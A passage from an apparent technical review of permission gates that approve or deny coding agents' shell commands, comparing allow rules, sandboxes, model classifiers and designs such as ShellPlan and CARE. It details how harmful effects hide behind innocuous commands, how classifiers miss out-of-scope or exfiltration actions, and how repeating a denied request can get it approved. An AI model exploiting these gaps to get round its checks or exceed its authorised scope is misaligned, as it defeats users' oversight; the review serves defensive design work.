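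Requiring approval for both would leave the gate very little to allow. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tells the model to use the shell for tests, linters, builds and read-only git queries, and to prefer other tools for reading and searching files. Most of the commands still run in the shell are therefore opaque. The sample allow rules in Zed's *tool permissions* include ones for `cargo build`, `cargo test`, `npm install` and `npm test`.

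The agent may also have just written the code that the command runs, since coding agents routinely edit a program and then test it. Gregory points out in *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All* that developer tools exist to run the developer's own code. An agent allowed to edit files freely and run such tools may in effect have permission to run anything.

The problem also arises outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that judged the command by its text rather than its effect. The 52 include harmful commands written in a form the filter missed, so fewer involved opaque programs.

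### Which program, with which words

One reply is that the gate only has to determine which program the shell will start and with which arguments. The gate's rules are about programs and arguments, so only uncertainty about those counts. Under the exact rule, `npm test` has one reading, while `$EDITOR notes.txt` has many because the program depends on the value of `$EDITOR`.

Some products that approve commands by prefix carefully set how many words the prefix must include. According to Barbaste and colleagues, when a user of the coding agent OpenCode chooses "always allow", the agent consults a table of about 130 entries that a language model generated. The table gives two words for `git` and three for `npm run`, so approving a commit produces the rule `git commit *` rather than `git *`. In the code editor VS Code, approving the prefix `npm run build` doesn't cover `npm run deploy`, according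 to Microsoft's documentation page *Manage approvals and permissions*.

This reply makes the principle consistent and shows why the gate can match `npm run build` against a rule. But it doesn't justify letting the command run, because the principle then covers nothing the program does. The project defines `build`, so anyone who edits `package.json` can change what `npm run build` does without changing the command or the rule.

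### Consent through an allow rule

Another reason to allow `npm test` is that a user who writes an allow rule for it accepts whatever the tests do. This is a better reason, since users are entitled to take risks with their own machines, but they may accept more risk than they realise.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash. Of these rules, Anthropic says 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as `python`, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Even if the latter, nearly half of the people who write such rules have in effect allowed every shell command.

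Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode drops allow rules for unrestricted shell access, interpreters with a wildcard and package managers' `run` commands, so that the classifier still reviews those commands. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete.

Consent also has to come from the user. A project's settings can include allow rules, which would otherwise let a stranger's repository grant permissions to the agent. Anthropic therefore applies these rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

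Even an informed user approves code that will change later. A gate could tie the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and ask again when the file changes. Joshi discusses this for hooks and lists as an unresolved problem that a hash of the configuration doesn't cover the scripts the configuration names. For tests, the hash would also have to cover the source code, which the agent changes constantly.

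### Limits on what the program can reach

A sandbox limits the damage even when the gate can't predict what a program will do, and it also restricts programs that permission rules don't cover. For example, Claude Code's rules against reading a file apply to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself.

But the agent needs write access to the project, so a sandbox that lets it work also lets a bad Makefile delete the source code. In their reports, Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked test suites and builds, and sandboxes that left writable project files unprotected.

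A sandboxed command can also write a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Some products therefore ask for approval before such files are edited. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), Claude Code asks before it writes shell startup files, git configuration and build-tool settings such as `.npmrc`, even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. VS Code added a similar prompt for certain sensitive files, according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Asking for approval works for files that rarely change, but it can't cover the tests and source code, which the agent has to edit to do its job.

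Tool makers can also reduce the problem. npm now blocks the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the project lists them as permitted, so `npm install` runs less unknown code, but the dependencies' code can still run when the tests load it.

### Reading the script as well

The gate could also read the Makefile or test script before it decides. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in the dangerous one, the tool that the command ran also deleted or overwrote a file that the request didn't mention. The tool was a shell script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

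A language model approved or rejected each command. In one condition, the same model first followed the files that the command referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the command's effects. In another, the system ran the command in a container without network access, recorded the command's effects, and restored the earlier state if the model rejected the command.

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
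|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reading the files let the approver prevent most of the harm, but it still blocked more than half of the harmless twins. It blocked every compiled twin, as failing closed requires, because the model couldn't read compiled code. Surprisingly, it also blocked 46% of the twins that were plain shell scripts, which the model could read in full. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of prediction. A stricter gate that analysed the script exactly would have the same problem with any `eval`, variables and other opaque programs inside the script.

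Observing the effects did far better on harmless commands but led to four more harmful outcomes. It can also miss harm if a program behaves differently the next time it runs or delays the harm. The benchmark didn't include attackers who adapted to the method.

Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. It blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the twin tasks. In Anthropic's own study, auto mode blocked 89% of commands whose text was clearly dangerous. The two studies used different classifier models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a reviewer given only a command's text can't be expected to catch harm that the text doesn't show.

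### Where Claude Code draws the line

Between `ls` and `npm test` are many commands that look harmless but sometimes aren't. For Manual mode, Anthropic documents exceptions to Claude Code's set of read-only commands. Each exception marks a fact that the program's name alone doesn't settle:

| Command | What it normally does | Why Claude Code asks |
|---|---|---|
| `find` with `-delete` or `-exec` | Lists files | The option deletes the files or runs another program on them |
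| `file` with `-m` or `-f` | Reports a file's type | The option makes `file` open other files |
| `docker` with `-H` or `--context` | In its read-only forms, shows the state of containers | The option selects a different Docker service |
| A read-only command with a network path on Windows | Reads a file | Opening the path can send the user's Windows credentials to another computer |
| `cd` into another directory, then `git` | Shows the state of a repository | Git can run hooks, which are programs stored in that directory |

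In the last row, each part qualifies as read-only, but the whole command doesn't. Using the strictest verdict on any part works only if no part affects the verdict on another. `cd` can affect the verdict on `git` by changing which repository it works on. Claude Code doesn't ask for permission when the `cd` leads to the directory the agent is already in, because the repository stays the same.

Joshi's catalogue shows how many facts "read-only" can depend on. Git reads settings from the repository, and those settings can name programs for git to run. Under Joshi's card P2, a gate may therefore treat `git status` or `git log` as read-only only if four conditions hold:

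1. No option points git to a different folder or configuration.
2. The same command doesn't change directory.
3. The command doesn't first create the files in which git stores a repository.
4. Neither the folder nor any folder above it contains the files of a bare repository (git's stored data without a working copy of the project) or a link to a store that nobody has verified.

A gate can check the first two from the text, and the third if it can tell which files the command writes. It has to look at the disk to check the fourth, so `git status` can be read-only in one folder and not in another. Joshi also mentions a cluster management tool whose configuration names a program that runs even when the user only reads.

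Even if a rule names the inner command of an environment runner such as `devbox run`, it doesn't determine which code runs. In `devbox run npm test`, the environment determines which `npm` runs. `npx` runs code from a package, which it may have to download first. `docker exec` runs its command in a container whose files may be quite different from the ones the gate can read.

Anthropic calls rules that constrain a command's arguments "fragile". For example, the rule `curl http://github.com/ *` is meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub. Because the rule compares text, it doesn't match the same request written with `https` or with its options in a different order. A server can also redirect a matching request to another site. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and letting the agent fetch pages with Claude Code's own tool, where a rule can name the domain. If the limit must hold,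 Anthropic says the sandbox's network list is needed too.

The position of a wildcard in an allow rule affects what the rule permits. `git log *` permits only the `log` subcommand, while `git * main` permits any subcommand and also options before it, including one that makes git run another program. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules like the second.

### What a clean parse establishes

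The effect of running a program depends on its arguments and on other factors, such as files, settings and the network. If the gate reads the text as the shell does, and every name has its usual meaning, a clean parse establishes which programs the shell may start, which arguments each may receive and which files the shell will open for redirects. It establishes nothing about those other factors and so, in general, nothing about what the programs will do.

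The gate should therefore allow a command only if it also meets one of two conditions. The first is that its effect is known to be acceptable for every S the gate can't rule out, as with `ls`. The second is that someone with authority over the machine has accepted the effect without knowing S, for example by writing a rule that allows `npm test`. `$EDITOR notes.txt` meets neither condition, because nobody has decided to accept whatever program the variable holds. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that an allowed command isn't necessarily harmless.

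A vendor can allow `ls` by default because it can know what the command does on every machine. It can't know what `make` does in a particular project, so rules for build tools and test runners should come from the user.

A user who allows `npm test` trusts the script defined in `package.json`, the tests, the source code they load, the test runner's settings and every dependency. That trust extends to all later versions of these, even those the agent edits. Allowing this two-word command therefore lets the agent run any code it can write into the project, within any limits the sandbox sets.

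## What a gate should do with an unclear command

A fail-closed gate must not silently allow a command it can't interpret, but it can respond in several ways. For example, if an agent requests `$(which python3) --version`, the gate can't identify the program from the text. It could ask the user, refuse the command with or without telling the agent to rewrite it, run the command in a sandbox, or pass it to a second model. The best choice depends largely on whether someone is available to answer.

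### Asking a person, for one use only

According to Anthropic, users can attach a comment to their answer when Claude Code asks for approval. If they refuse with a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. A refusal without a comment usually ends the turn.

Asking the user works best when they have information the gate lacks. For example, a user with only one copy of Python knows what `which python3` will print. But often the user has only the same command text as the gate, and users read prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows. The prompt should therefore show which part of the command the gate couldn't determine.

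An approval of an unclear command should cover only one use. A user who approves `$EDITOR notes.txt` is thinking of the editor that the variable names today. A saved rule would approve the same text next week, when it might start a different program. In the notation of the exact rule, the user approves one reading r, while a rule for the string s allows every reading in R(s, K).

According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow, and otherwise offers a one-time approval. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI (2026). Zed lets users approve a request to go beyond its sandbox for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always. The longer approvals suit a request that names what it covers, such as network access to `github.com`, but not a request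 to run an unclear command without the sandbox.

An approval should apply only to the command that the user saw. According to Docker's *Permissions* documentation, if a user's hook rewrites a command after the first checks, Docker Agent repeats its mandatory checks and permission rules. If these now require asking the user, an earlier approval doesn't count.

The drawback is that a developer who needs the same unclear command every day has to approve it every day. The best remedy is usually to rewrite the command in a literal form that a rule can safely cover.

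### Refusing, and asking for a literal command

A plain refusal works without anyone present and suits commands the user wouldn't approve in any form. For other commands it wastes work, because an agent that isn't told what was wrong may repeat the command, try random variations or give up.

A refusal with a reason can lead to a command that the gate understands:

1. The agent requests `$(which python3) --version`. The gate refuses and explains that the program's name must appear in the text.
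2. The agent requests `which python3`, which the rules allow, and gets `/usr/bin/python3`.
3. The agent requests `/usr/bin/python3 --version`, and the gate checks it against the rules.

The gate applies the same rules to the rewritten command as to any other, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent to rewrite it safely. Writing out the path also prevents the lookup from returning a different path when the command runs than it did during the check.

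Zed refuses variables and substitutions in this way. It also tells the model not to use these forms in the description of its terminal tool, so a model that follows the description avoids the refusal.

Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode blocks a forced recursive delete if the target is a variable that the conversation never assigns. The block clears if the agent repeats the command with the actual path, or if the user names that path.

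Some commands shouldn't be rewritten this way. If a variable holds an access token, writing out its value copies the token into the conversation and any logs. A long script with loops may also be impractical to write out. When the gate refuses a command, its message should name the required form, because an agent told only that a word is forbidden may look for another word with the same effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a denial in auto mode includes an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

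### ShellPlan, the strictest design

Li's ShellPlan takes this approach furthest. All eight products Li examined parse the command themselves and then pass the original string to a shell, which interprets it again. Li counted 171 public advisories about shell approval checks from July 2025 to October 2026, of which 58 concern ten mainstream agents and 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw.

ShellPlan interprets the string only once:

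1. It compiles the command into a plan, a tree of programs, arguments, assignments and redirects. Every program's name must be literal, so `$EDITOR notes.txt` doesn't compile and goes to the developer.
2. It checks every part of the plan against the rules. For 20 common programs, it also has a specification of the permitted options and the number of file names.
3. It expands variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again. This covers the case in which a wildcard turns a file name into an option.
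4. It starts each program directly through `execve`, the operating system call for running a program.

If a check in the third step fails, earlier commands in the same line may already have run. But Li proves that if ShellPlan rejects the plan before execution, it starts none of the requested programs and opens none of the redirect targets. It may run only a few fixed, read-only checks of its own.

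A second theorem limits which programs can start and which files can change. It covers only programs with specifications and assumes they behave as specified. It does not cover `npm` or `pytest`, because they run the project's own code.

The specifications mattered as much as the single interpretation. An earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of 55 test commands in which a common program had a prohibited side effect.

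### The ten-model test

Li tested six frontier models and four smaller ones on 19 tasks. Nine tasks contained an attack, six were standard development work, and four called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Each model did every task with no gate, with the gate from the coding agent Roo Code, with a language model as judge, and with ShellPlan, for 760 runs in all.

All three gates had the same rules, which allowed 15 inspection commands and denied three others. No person was available to approve commands, so any that would normally have prompted a request for approval failed. The agent could try another command or use a separate file-reading tool, within a fixed number of turns.

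| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 |
| Roo Code's | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 |
| Language model | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 |

Agents completed 19 fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate, and 15 of those were tasks that Li wrote to provoke refusals. The total of 74 therefore probably overstates the loss in ordinary work. It also includes losses that a user could have prevented by answering a question.

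ShellPlan refused the first command in all 40 unsupported-syntax tasks, yet agents finished 25 of them by rewriting the command or using another tool. The frontier models finished 20 of 24 and the smaller models 5 of 16. Asking for a rewrite therefore works well with a strong model, but a weak one often leaves the task unfinished, as it would after a plain refusal.

With zero successes in 90 attack runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. In another 250 runs with other attack tasks, no attack succeeded against ShellPlan, while 146 succeeded with no gate. The closest alternative, the language model, preserved more of the harmless work but let six attacks through. It took a median of six seconds per task, compared with 1.28 milliseconds for ShellPlan.

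### ShellPlan on recorded agent sessions

The commands agents write for test tasks may not resemble the ones they normally write, so Li also replayed 60 recorded agent sessions containing 1,457 shell commands. Li set the procedure before running the study. The main measure was how many read-only commands ShellPlan would accept.

In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 such commands, or 75%. In 12 sessions with the agent OpenHands, it accepted none of 108. Every OpenHands command began by changing to the project directory with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

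Two commands, `cd` and `nl`, accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals. `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file, was missing from the rules. A developer could therefore prevent many of the refusals by filling gaps in the rules, although supporting `cd` means tracking how it affects every later command. A harness can also avoid the problem with `cd` by taking the directory as a separate input. Zed's terminal tool does this, and its instructions to the model are not to put `cd` in the command.

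Almost all the commands that ShellPlan accepted were harmless. It accepted 348 in the SWE-bench sessions. Five of them updated git's index, a file where git caches the project's state, and none broke the read-only policy in any other way. Li compared 343 of the accepted commands with Bash, and all produced exactly the same output. In a separate collection of 1,523 shell commands, ShellPlan accepted only 434, and one of those printed something different from Bash.

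A replay can't show how the agents would have responded to the refusals, or rule out faults in ShellPlan. Li audited three successive versions and found eight security faults in the first, six in the second and one remaining edge case in the third. The code has to reproduce much of Bash's behaviour, so an independent audit might well find more.

### Running the command in a sandbox

A gate may allow an unclear command to run in a sandbox if the user would accept anything that any program could do within the sandbox's limits. This satisfies the exact rule, because the verdict is "allow" for every possible reading of the command.

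Running the command in a sandbox is the best response for scripts too complicated to rewrite. Zed's *Sandboxing* calls permission rules "of limited use" for such scripts. `$(which python3) --version` could also run in a sandbox like Codex's without the user's approval, since it normally writes nothing and doesn't use the network.

In Li's tests, 968 commands that violated a read-only policy ran in the Codex sandbox that permits writing to the project. None changed a file outside the project. In another test, all 20 commands meant to change ordinary project files succeeded, which the setting allows by design.

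The main weakness is therefore damage to the project itself, which a disposable copy or a recent commit stored elsewhere makes recoverable.

The other weakness is that, by default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve the retry with no prompt. A strict setting turns off these retries. If an unclear command fails because the sandbox blocked it, the command needed something beyond the limits the user accepted, so the gate should require a new approval for that one retry.

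Anthropic describes a narrower exception for network access. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and auto mode's reviewer judges the list together with the command. If the reviewer approves the list, the agent can reach those hosts for that command only.

### Passing the command to a second model

If no person is available to review an unclear command, a second model can review it. Unlike a parser, the model estimates whether the command is acceptable without checking every possible reading, so its approval can't give the guarantee that the exact rule requires.

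Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode by default. According to Anthropic, the user's rules apply first, with exceptions such as overly broad allow rules. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory then run without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

Anthropic says the classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most tool outputs. This makes it harder for the agent to argue for an action, or for text in a web page to influence the decision directly.

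This context is enough to resolve some unclear commands. For example, if the agent runs a script it wrote earlier in the session, the classifier can judge the script's contents.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
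| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but increases false allows. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent.

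After outside testers from Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, and its miss rate on their attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the study where auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6% of the same commands. If the earlier example uses 0.136 for q, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful command, asking saves about 4.9 seconds per command, less than the 15 seconds it takes. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the danger was visible in the text of the commands, so neither result shows how well people or models judge unclear commands.

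### When the reviewer doesn't know what the user allowed

Outside researchers found much higher error rates for harder cases. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The benchmark has 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything the benchmark's reference answer didn't permit.

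During the tasks, the reviewers in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The reviewers in Codex approved 93% and blocked 10%, and those in Qwen Code approved 80% and blocked 31%.

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's because the benchmark's requests were deliberately written to leave out part of what the user wants. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs.

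Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects, in which environment and for which component, the agent could change. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: before → after | Authorised actions blocked: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

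Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold alone couldn't have achieved. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with these sentences, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger reviewer without the sentences didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model approved fewer out-of-scope actions only because it refused to give second-stage verdicts, and Claude Code counts those refusals as blocks.

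Cancelling a job by its number is like running an unclear command, because the number doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test procedure with several models, reviewers who had the written rules but no tool outputs approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the outputs. Withholding outputs protects a reviewer from instructions planted in them, but it can also hide a fact the reviewer needs to decide, such as who owns the job.

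The verdicts of Claude Code's reviewer also varied between attempts. In three evaluations under the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions. An agent may therefore get a denied request approved by repeating it, so a gate should store the denial and apply it to identical requests until the user overrides it.

The sentences came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often aren't. Yang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the reviewer. The results support writing down what the agent may change before relying on a model reviewer, but they don't show that doing so protects against an attack.

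### When nobody can answer

In an unattended run, "ask" must become "deny". If an unanswered question counts as consent, the gate stops only what a deny rule names. A fallback such as max(ask, W(s)) then lets unclear commands run when nobody is watching. The user's own ask rules also lose their effect, so someone who wanted to check each `git push` would learn about it only after the code was public. In one of the products Li tested, unattended runs turn "ask" into "allow" by default.

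Docker Agent and Claude Code each have a mode that can deny calls without asking the user. Docker Agent's "restricted" mode labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. It allows safe calls and denies the others unless a rule allows them. Anthropic says Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies almost every call that would otherwise lead to a prompt.

| | Docker Agent, restricted | Claude Code, `dontAsk` |
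|---|---|---|
| Recognised read-only command | Runs | Runs |
| Command that an allow rule covers | Runs | Runs |
| Unknown command that no rule covers | Denied | Denied |
| Command that matches only an ask rule | A rule from a configuration file gives way to the mode's verdict, while one set for the session still prompts | Denied |

`dontAsk` handles ask rules better than Docker Agent does in an unattended run. In Docker Agent, a session ask rule could leave the run waiting for an answer, and a configuration ask rule has no effect on a command labelled safe. Docker also says restricted mode isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

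Users have to choose either mode explicitly, but recent versions of Claude Code also fail closed without `dontAsk`. If no mode is set, a non-interactive run starts in Manual mode and denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule, a hook or the calling program approves it.

Sometimes the gate can't tell whether the user is still there. For commands that would delete important directories, Claude Code's auto mode shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing a key. If nobody answers, auto mode denies the command and tells the model what to do instead. Anthropic says that after three unanswered prompts, auto mode denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. The same design would suit unclear commands in general.

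A designer could therefore choose the response as follows:

| Who can answer | First response | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A user at the keyboard | Refuse and request a literal command | Ask, for one use |
| A user who may have left | Refuse and request a literal command | Ask with a time limit, then deny |
| Nobody, but a sandbox protects everything of value | Run the command in the sandbox | Deny any attempt to leave it |
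| Nobody, and no such sandbox | Refuse and request a literal command | Deny, or use a second model if the possible harm is small and the user has stated the scope |

A gate should try to have an unclear command rewritten before asking the user about it, because a rewrite doesn't interrupt the user. A denial also needn't be final. Claude Code lists most actions that its classifier blocks under "Recently blocked", where the user can later approve one for the agent to retry.

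## What the strict default costs

Each approval request from a fail-closed gate interrupts the user, and each refusal stops some work or makes the agent do it in more steps. After enough requests about harmless commands, users stop reading the requests and approve dangerous commands too, which is known as approval fatigue.

All three drawbacks get worse as the gate stops more harmless commands. *CARE*, published in July 2026, measures how many harmless commands are stopped at several levels of strictness.

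### How CARE scores a command

The gate first puts the command into a standard form, for example by removing a `sh -c` wrapper. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- The program score comes from a list of about 250 names. It is 0 for programs that only read, such as `ls`, 0.40 for programs that transfer data over the network, and 0.35 for any program not on the list.
- The path score depends on which files the command touches. Reading a system file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70.
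- The pattern score is high if the command matches one of 139 rules for known dangerous commands.
- The structure score covers constructs that can hide code. An ordinary command substitution scores 0.30 and `eval` scores 0.90.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

By default, the gate allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and marks anything in between as a warning. The static version also blocks commands marked as warnings. The full version sends them to a language model unless there is already strong evidence, such as a write to a protected path.

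For example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a finished build to another server. `rsync` scores 0.40 as a network program, and a rule about transfers between machines gives a pattern score of 0.75. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, so the static version blocks this routine command, but the model in the full version allowed it.

A program that isn't on the list scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 if nothing else about the command is suspicious. That is below 0.15, so the gate allows it, which counts as failing open under the exact rule. `$EDITOR notes.txt` would presumably get the same score, since `$EDITOR` isn't a listed name either.

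The gate also scores a command it can't parse on the remaining evidence, unless the command contains a high-risk word. In a test with 65 dangerous Bash commands, the parser failed on 11%. The paper counts these failures as denials, but that is correct only if every one of those commands contained a high-risk word.

### The price of a stricter threshold

The main test in *CARE* has 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones come mostly from public collections of attack techniques. Of the 329 safe ones, 299 come from NL2Bash, a public collection of Bash commands with English descriptions, and 30 are common developer commands. At the default threshold, the static version blocked 76% of the dangerous commands and 1.8% of the safe ones. The full version blocked the same share of dangerous commands and half as many safe ones, a difference of only three commands, all `rsync` transfers.

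The paper also varies the lower threshold of the static version. The table below applies the resulting block rates to 100 dangerous and 9,900 safe commands, matching the paper's illustrative 1% share of dangerous commands.

| Threshold | Dangerous commands blocked (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 9,900) | Share of blocked commands that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 | about 2,590 | 4% |
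| 0.10 | 97 | about 2,290 | 4% |
| 0.15 (default) | 76 | about 180 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 65 | about 180 | 27% |
| 0.30 | 36 | about 150 | 19% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 catches 11 more dangerous commands without blocking any more safe ones. Lowering it to 0.10 catches another 21 but blocks about 2,100 more safe commands, or roughly 100 for each additional dangerous command caught. Lowering it to 0.05 blocks still more safe commands and catches no more dangerous ones.

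The jump in blocks occurs in the range where unlisted programs score. With a threshold of 0.10, the gate blocks every unlisted program, and with 0.15 it allows them unless something else raises the score. A network program with no other warning signs scores 0.12, which is also in this range. The paper doesn't break down the extra blocks, but these two groups probably account for many of them. The figure of 100 false blocks per catch therefore results partly from failing closed on programs outside the gate's list of about 250 names.

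That price depends heavily on how common dangerous commands are. If their share is π, the number of extra false blocks for each extra catch is

(0.2128 / 0.2091) × (1 − π) / π ≈ (1 − π) / π,

where 0.2128 and 0.2091 are the increases in the two block rates between 0.15 and 0.10. With one dangerous command in a thousand, the price is about 1,000 false blocks per catch, and with one in ten it is about 9. The paper says that public collections can't supply the true share.

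The commands are also curated. On three other samples of safe commands, the static version blocked 9% to 16% at the default threshold, rather than 1.8%. Those samples come from a pool in which nearly a third of the commands were chosen because they look dangerous, so the rate for ordinary work may well be lower. Still, the lowest of these rates would mean about 890 false blocks per 10,000 commands instead of 180.

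The language model that judges commands in the full version can also let through ones that the static version would block. In another test, the model Qwen3-Coder wrote 600 commands in response to attack prompts, and the researchers used a container to run those that each gate allowed. Without a gate, 75% ran successfully. The static version reduced this to 37%, but the full version only to 52.5%. The paper suggests that the judge was too lenient because it was also Qwen3-Coder. A judge from another model family might do better, but the paper didn't test one.

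### The time spent answering

Suppose the gate asks the user about every command it would otherwise block, and each question takes 15 seconds to answer. Per 10,000 commands, the user would answer about 256 questions at the default threshold, which would take just over an hour. At the stricter threshold, the user would answer about 2,384, which would take about ten hours.

The extra ten hours may be worth it. If a dangerous command sets the user back ten hours of work, as in the earlier example, refusing just one of the 21 additional dangerous commands makes up for the extra time. This assumes the user is still reading the questions when that command comes up.

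The 15-second figure is an assumption. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people spent 142 seconds approving or denying 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. But those actions were simulated and described in plain language, whereas a developer has to work out what a shell command does and then return to their earlier work.

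Permission requests are also common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent runs, and says that one request to restructure a module can lead to dozens of approval prompts. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

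### Work that stops or takes longer

A gate that refuses commands instead of asking the user for approval saves the user time but may make the agent take longer. *CARE* measures this with 300 harmless tasks, each a request in English for something a shell command can do. The agent had up to five turns per task, so it could try again after a refusal.

| Gate | Safe commands blocked in the main test | Refusals in the 300 tasks | Tasks solved | Average turns |
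|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 65.3% | 1.69 |
| CARE, full version | 0.9% | 4 | 65.3% | 1.70 |
| CARE, static version | 1.8% | 16 | 64.3% | 1.74 |
| A language model that judges every command | 11.3% | 176 | 57.7% | 2.11 |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 45.9% | 529 | 49.3% | 2.86 |

At its default threshold, the gate barely reduces the share of tasks the agent solves. The effect is similar with only one turn per task, where the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks without a gate, 57.0% with the full version and 55.7% with the static one.

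The paper doesn't test the 0.10 threshold on these tasks. That setting blocked 23% of the safe commands in the main test, which puts it between the last two rows of the table. A loss of 8 to 16 percentage points is therefore a reasonable guess, but a rough one, because gates with the same block rate may block different commands. Li's ShellPlan, which is stricter about syntax, lost 19 points on a different set of tasks.

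Refusals do less harm when the agent can recover from them. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another way. These retries are easy to tolerate at auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, or about two refusals in 500 commands. A gate with a 23% rate would wrongly refuse 115 of those commands, and would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session in fewer than a hundred.

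### How closely people read

The most widely quoted evidence of approval fatigue is also the weakest. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't establish fatigue, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. This is suggestive, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety.

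Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which helps with `rm` but not with a command like `make`, which can do damage while looking harmless.

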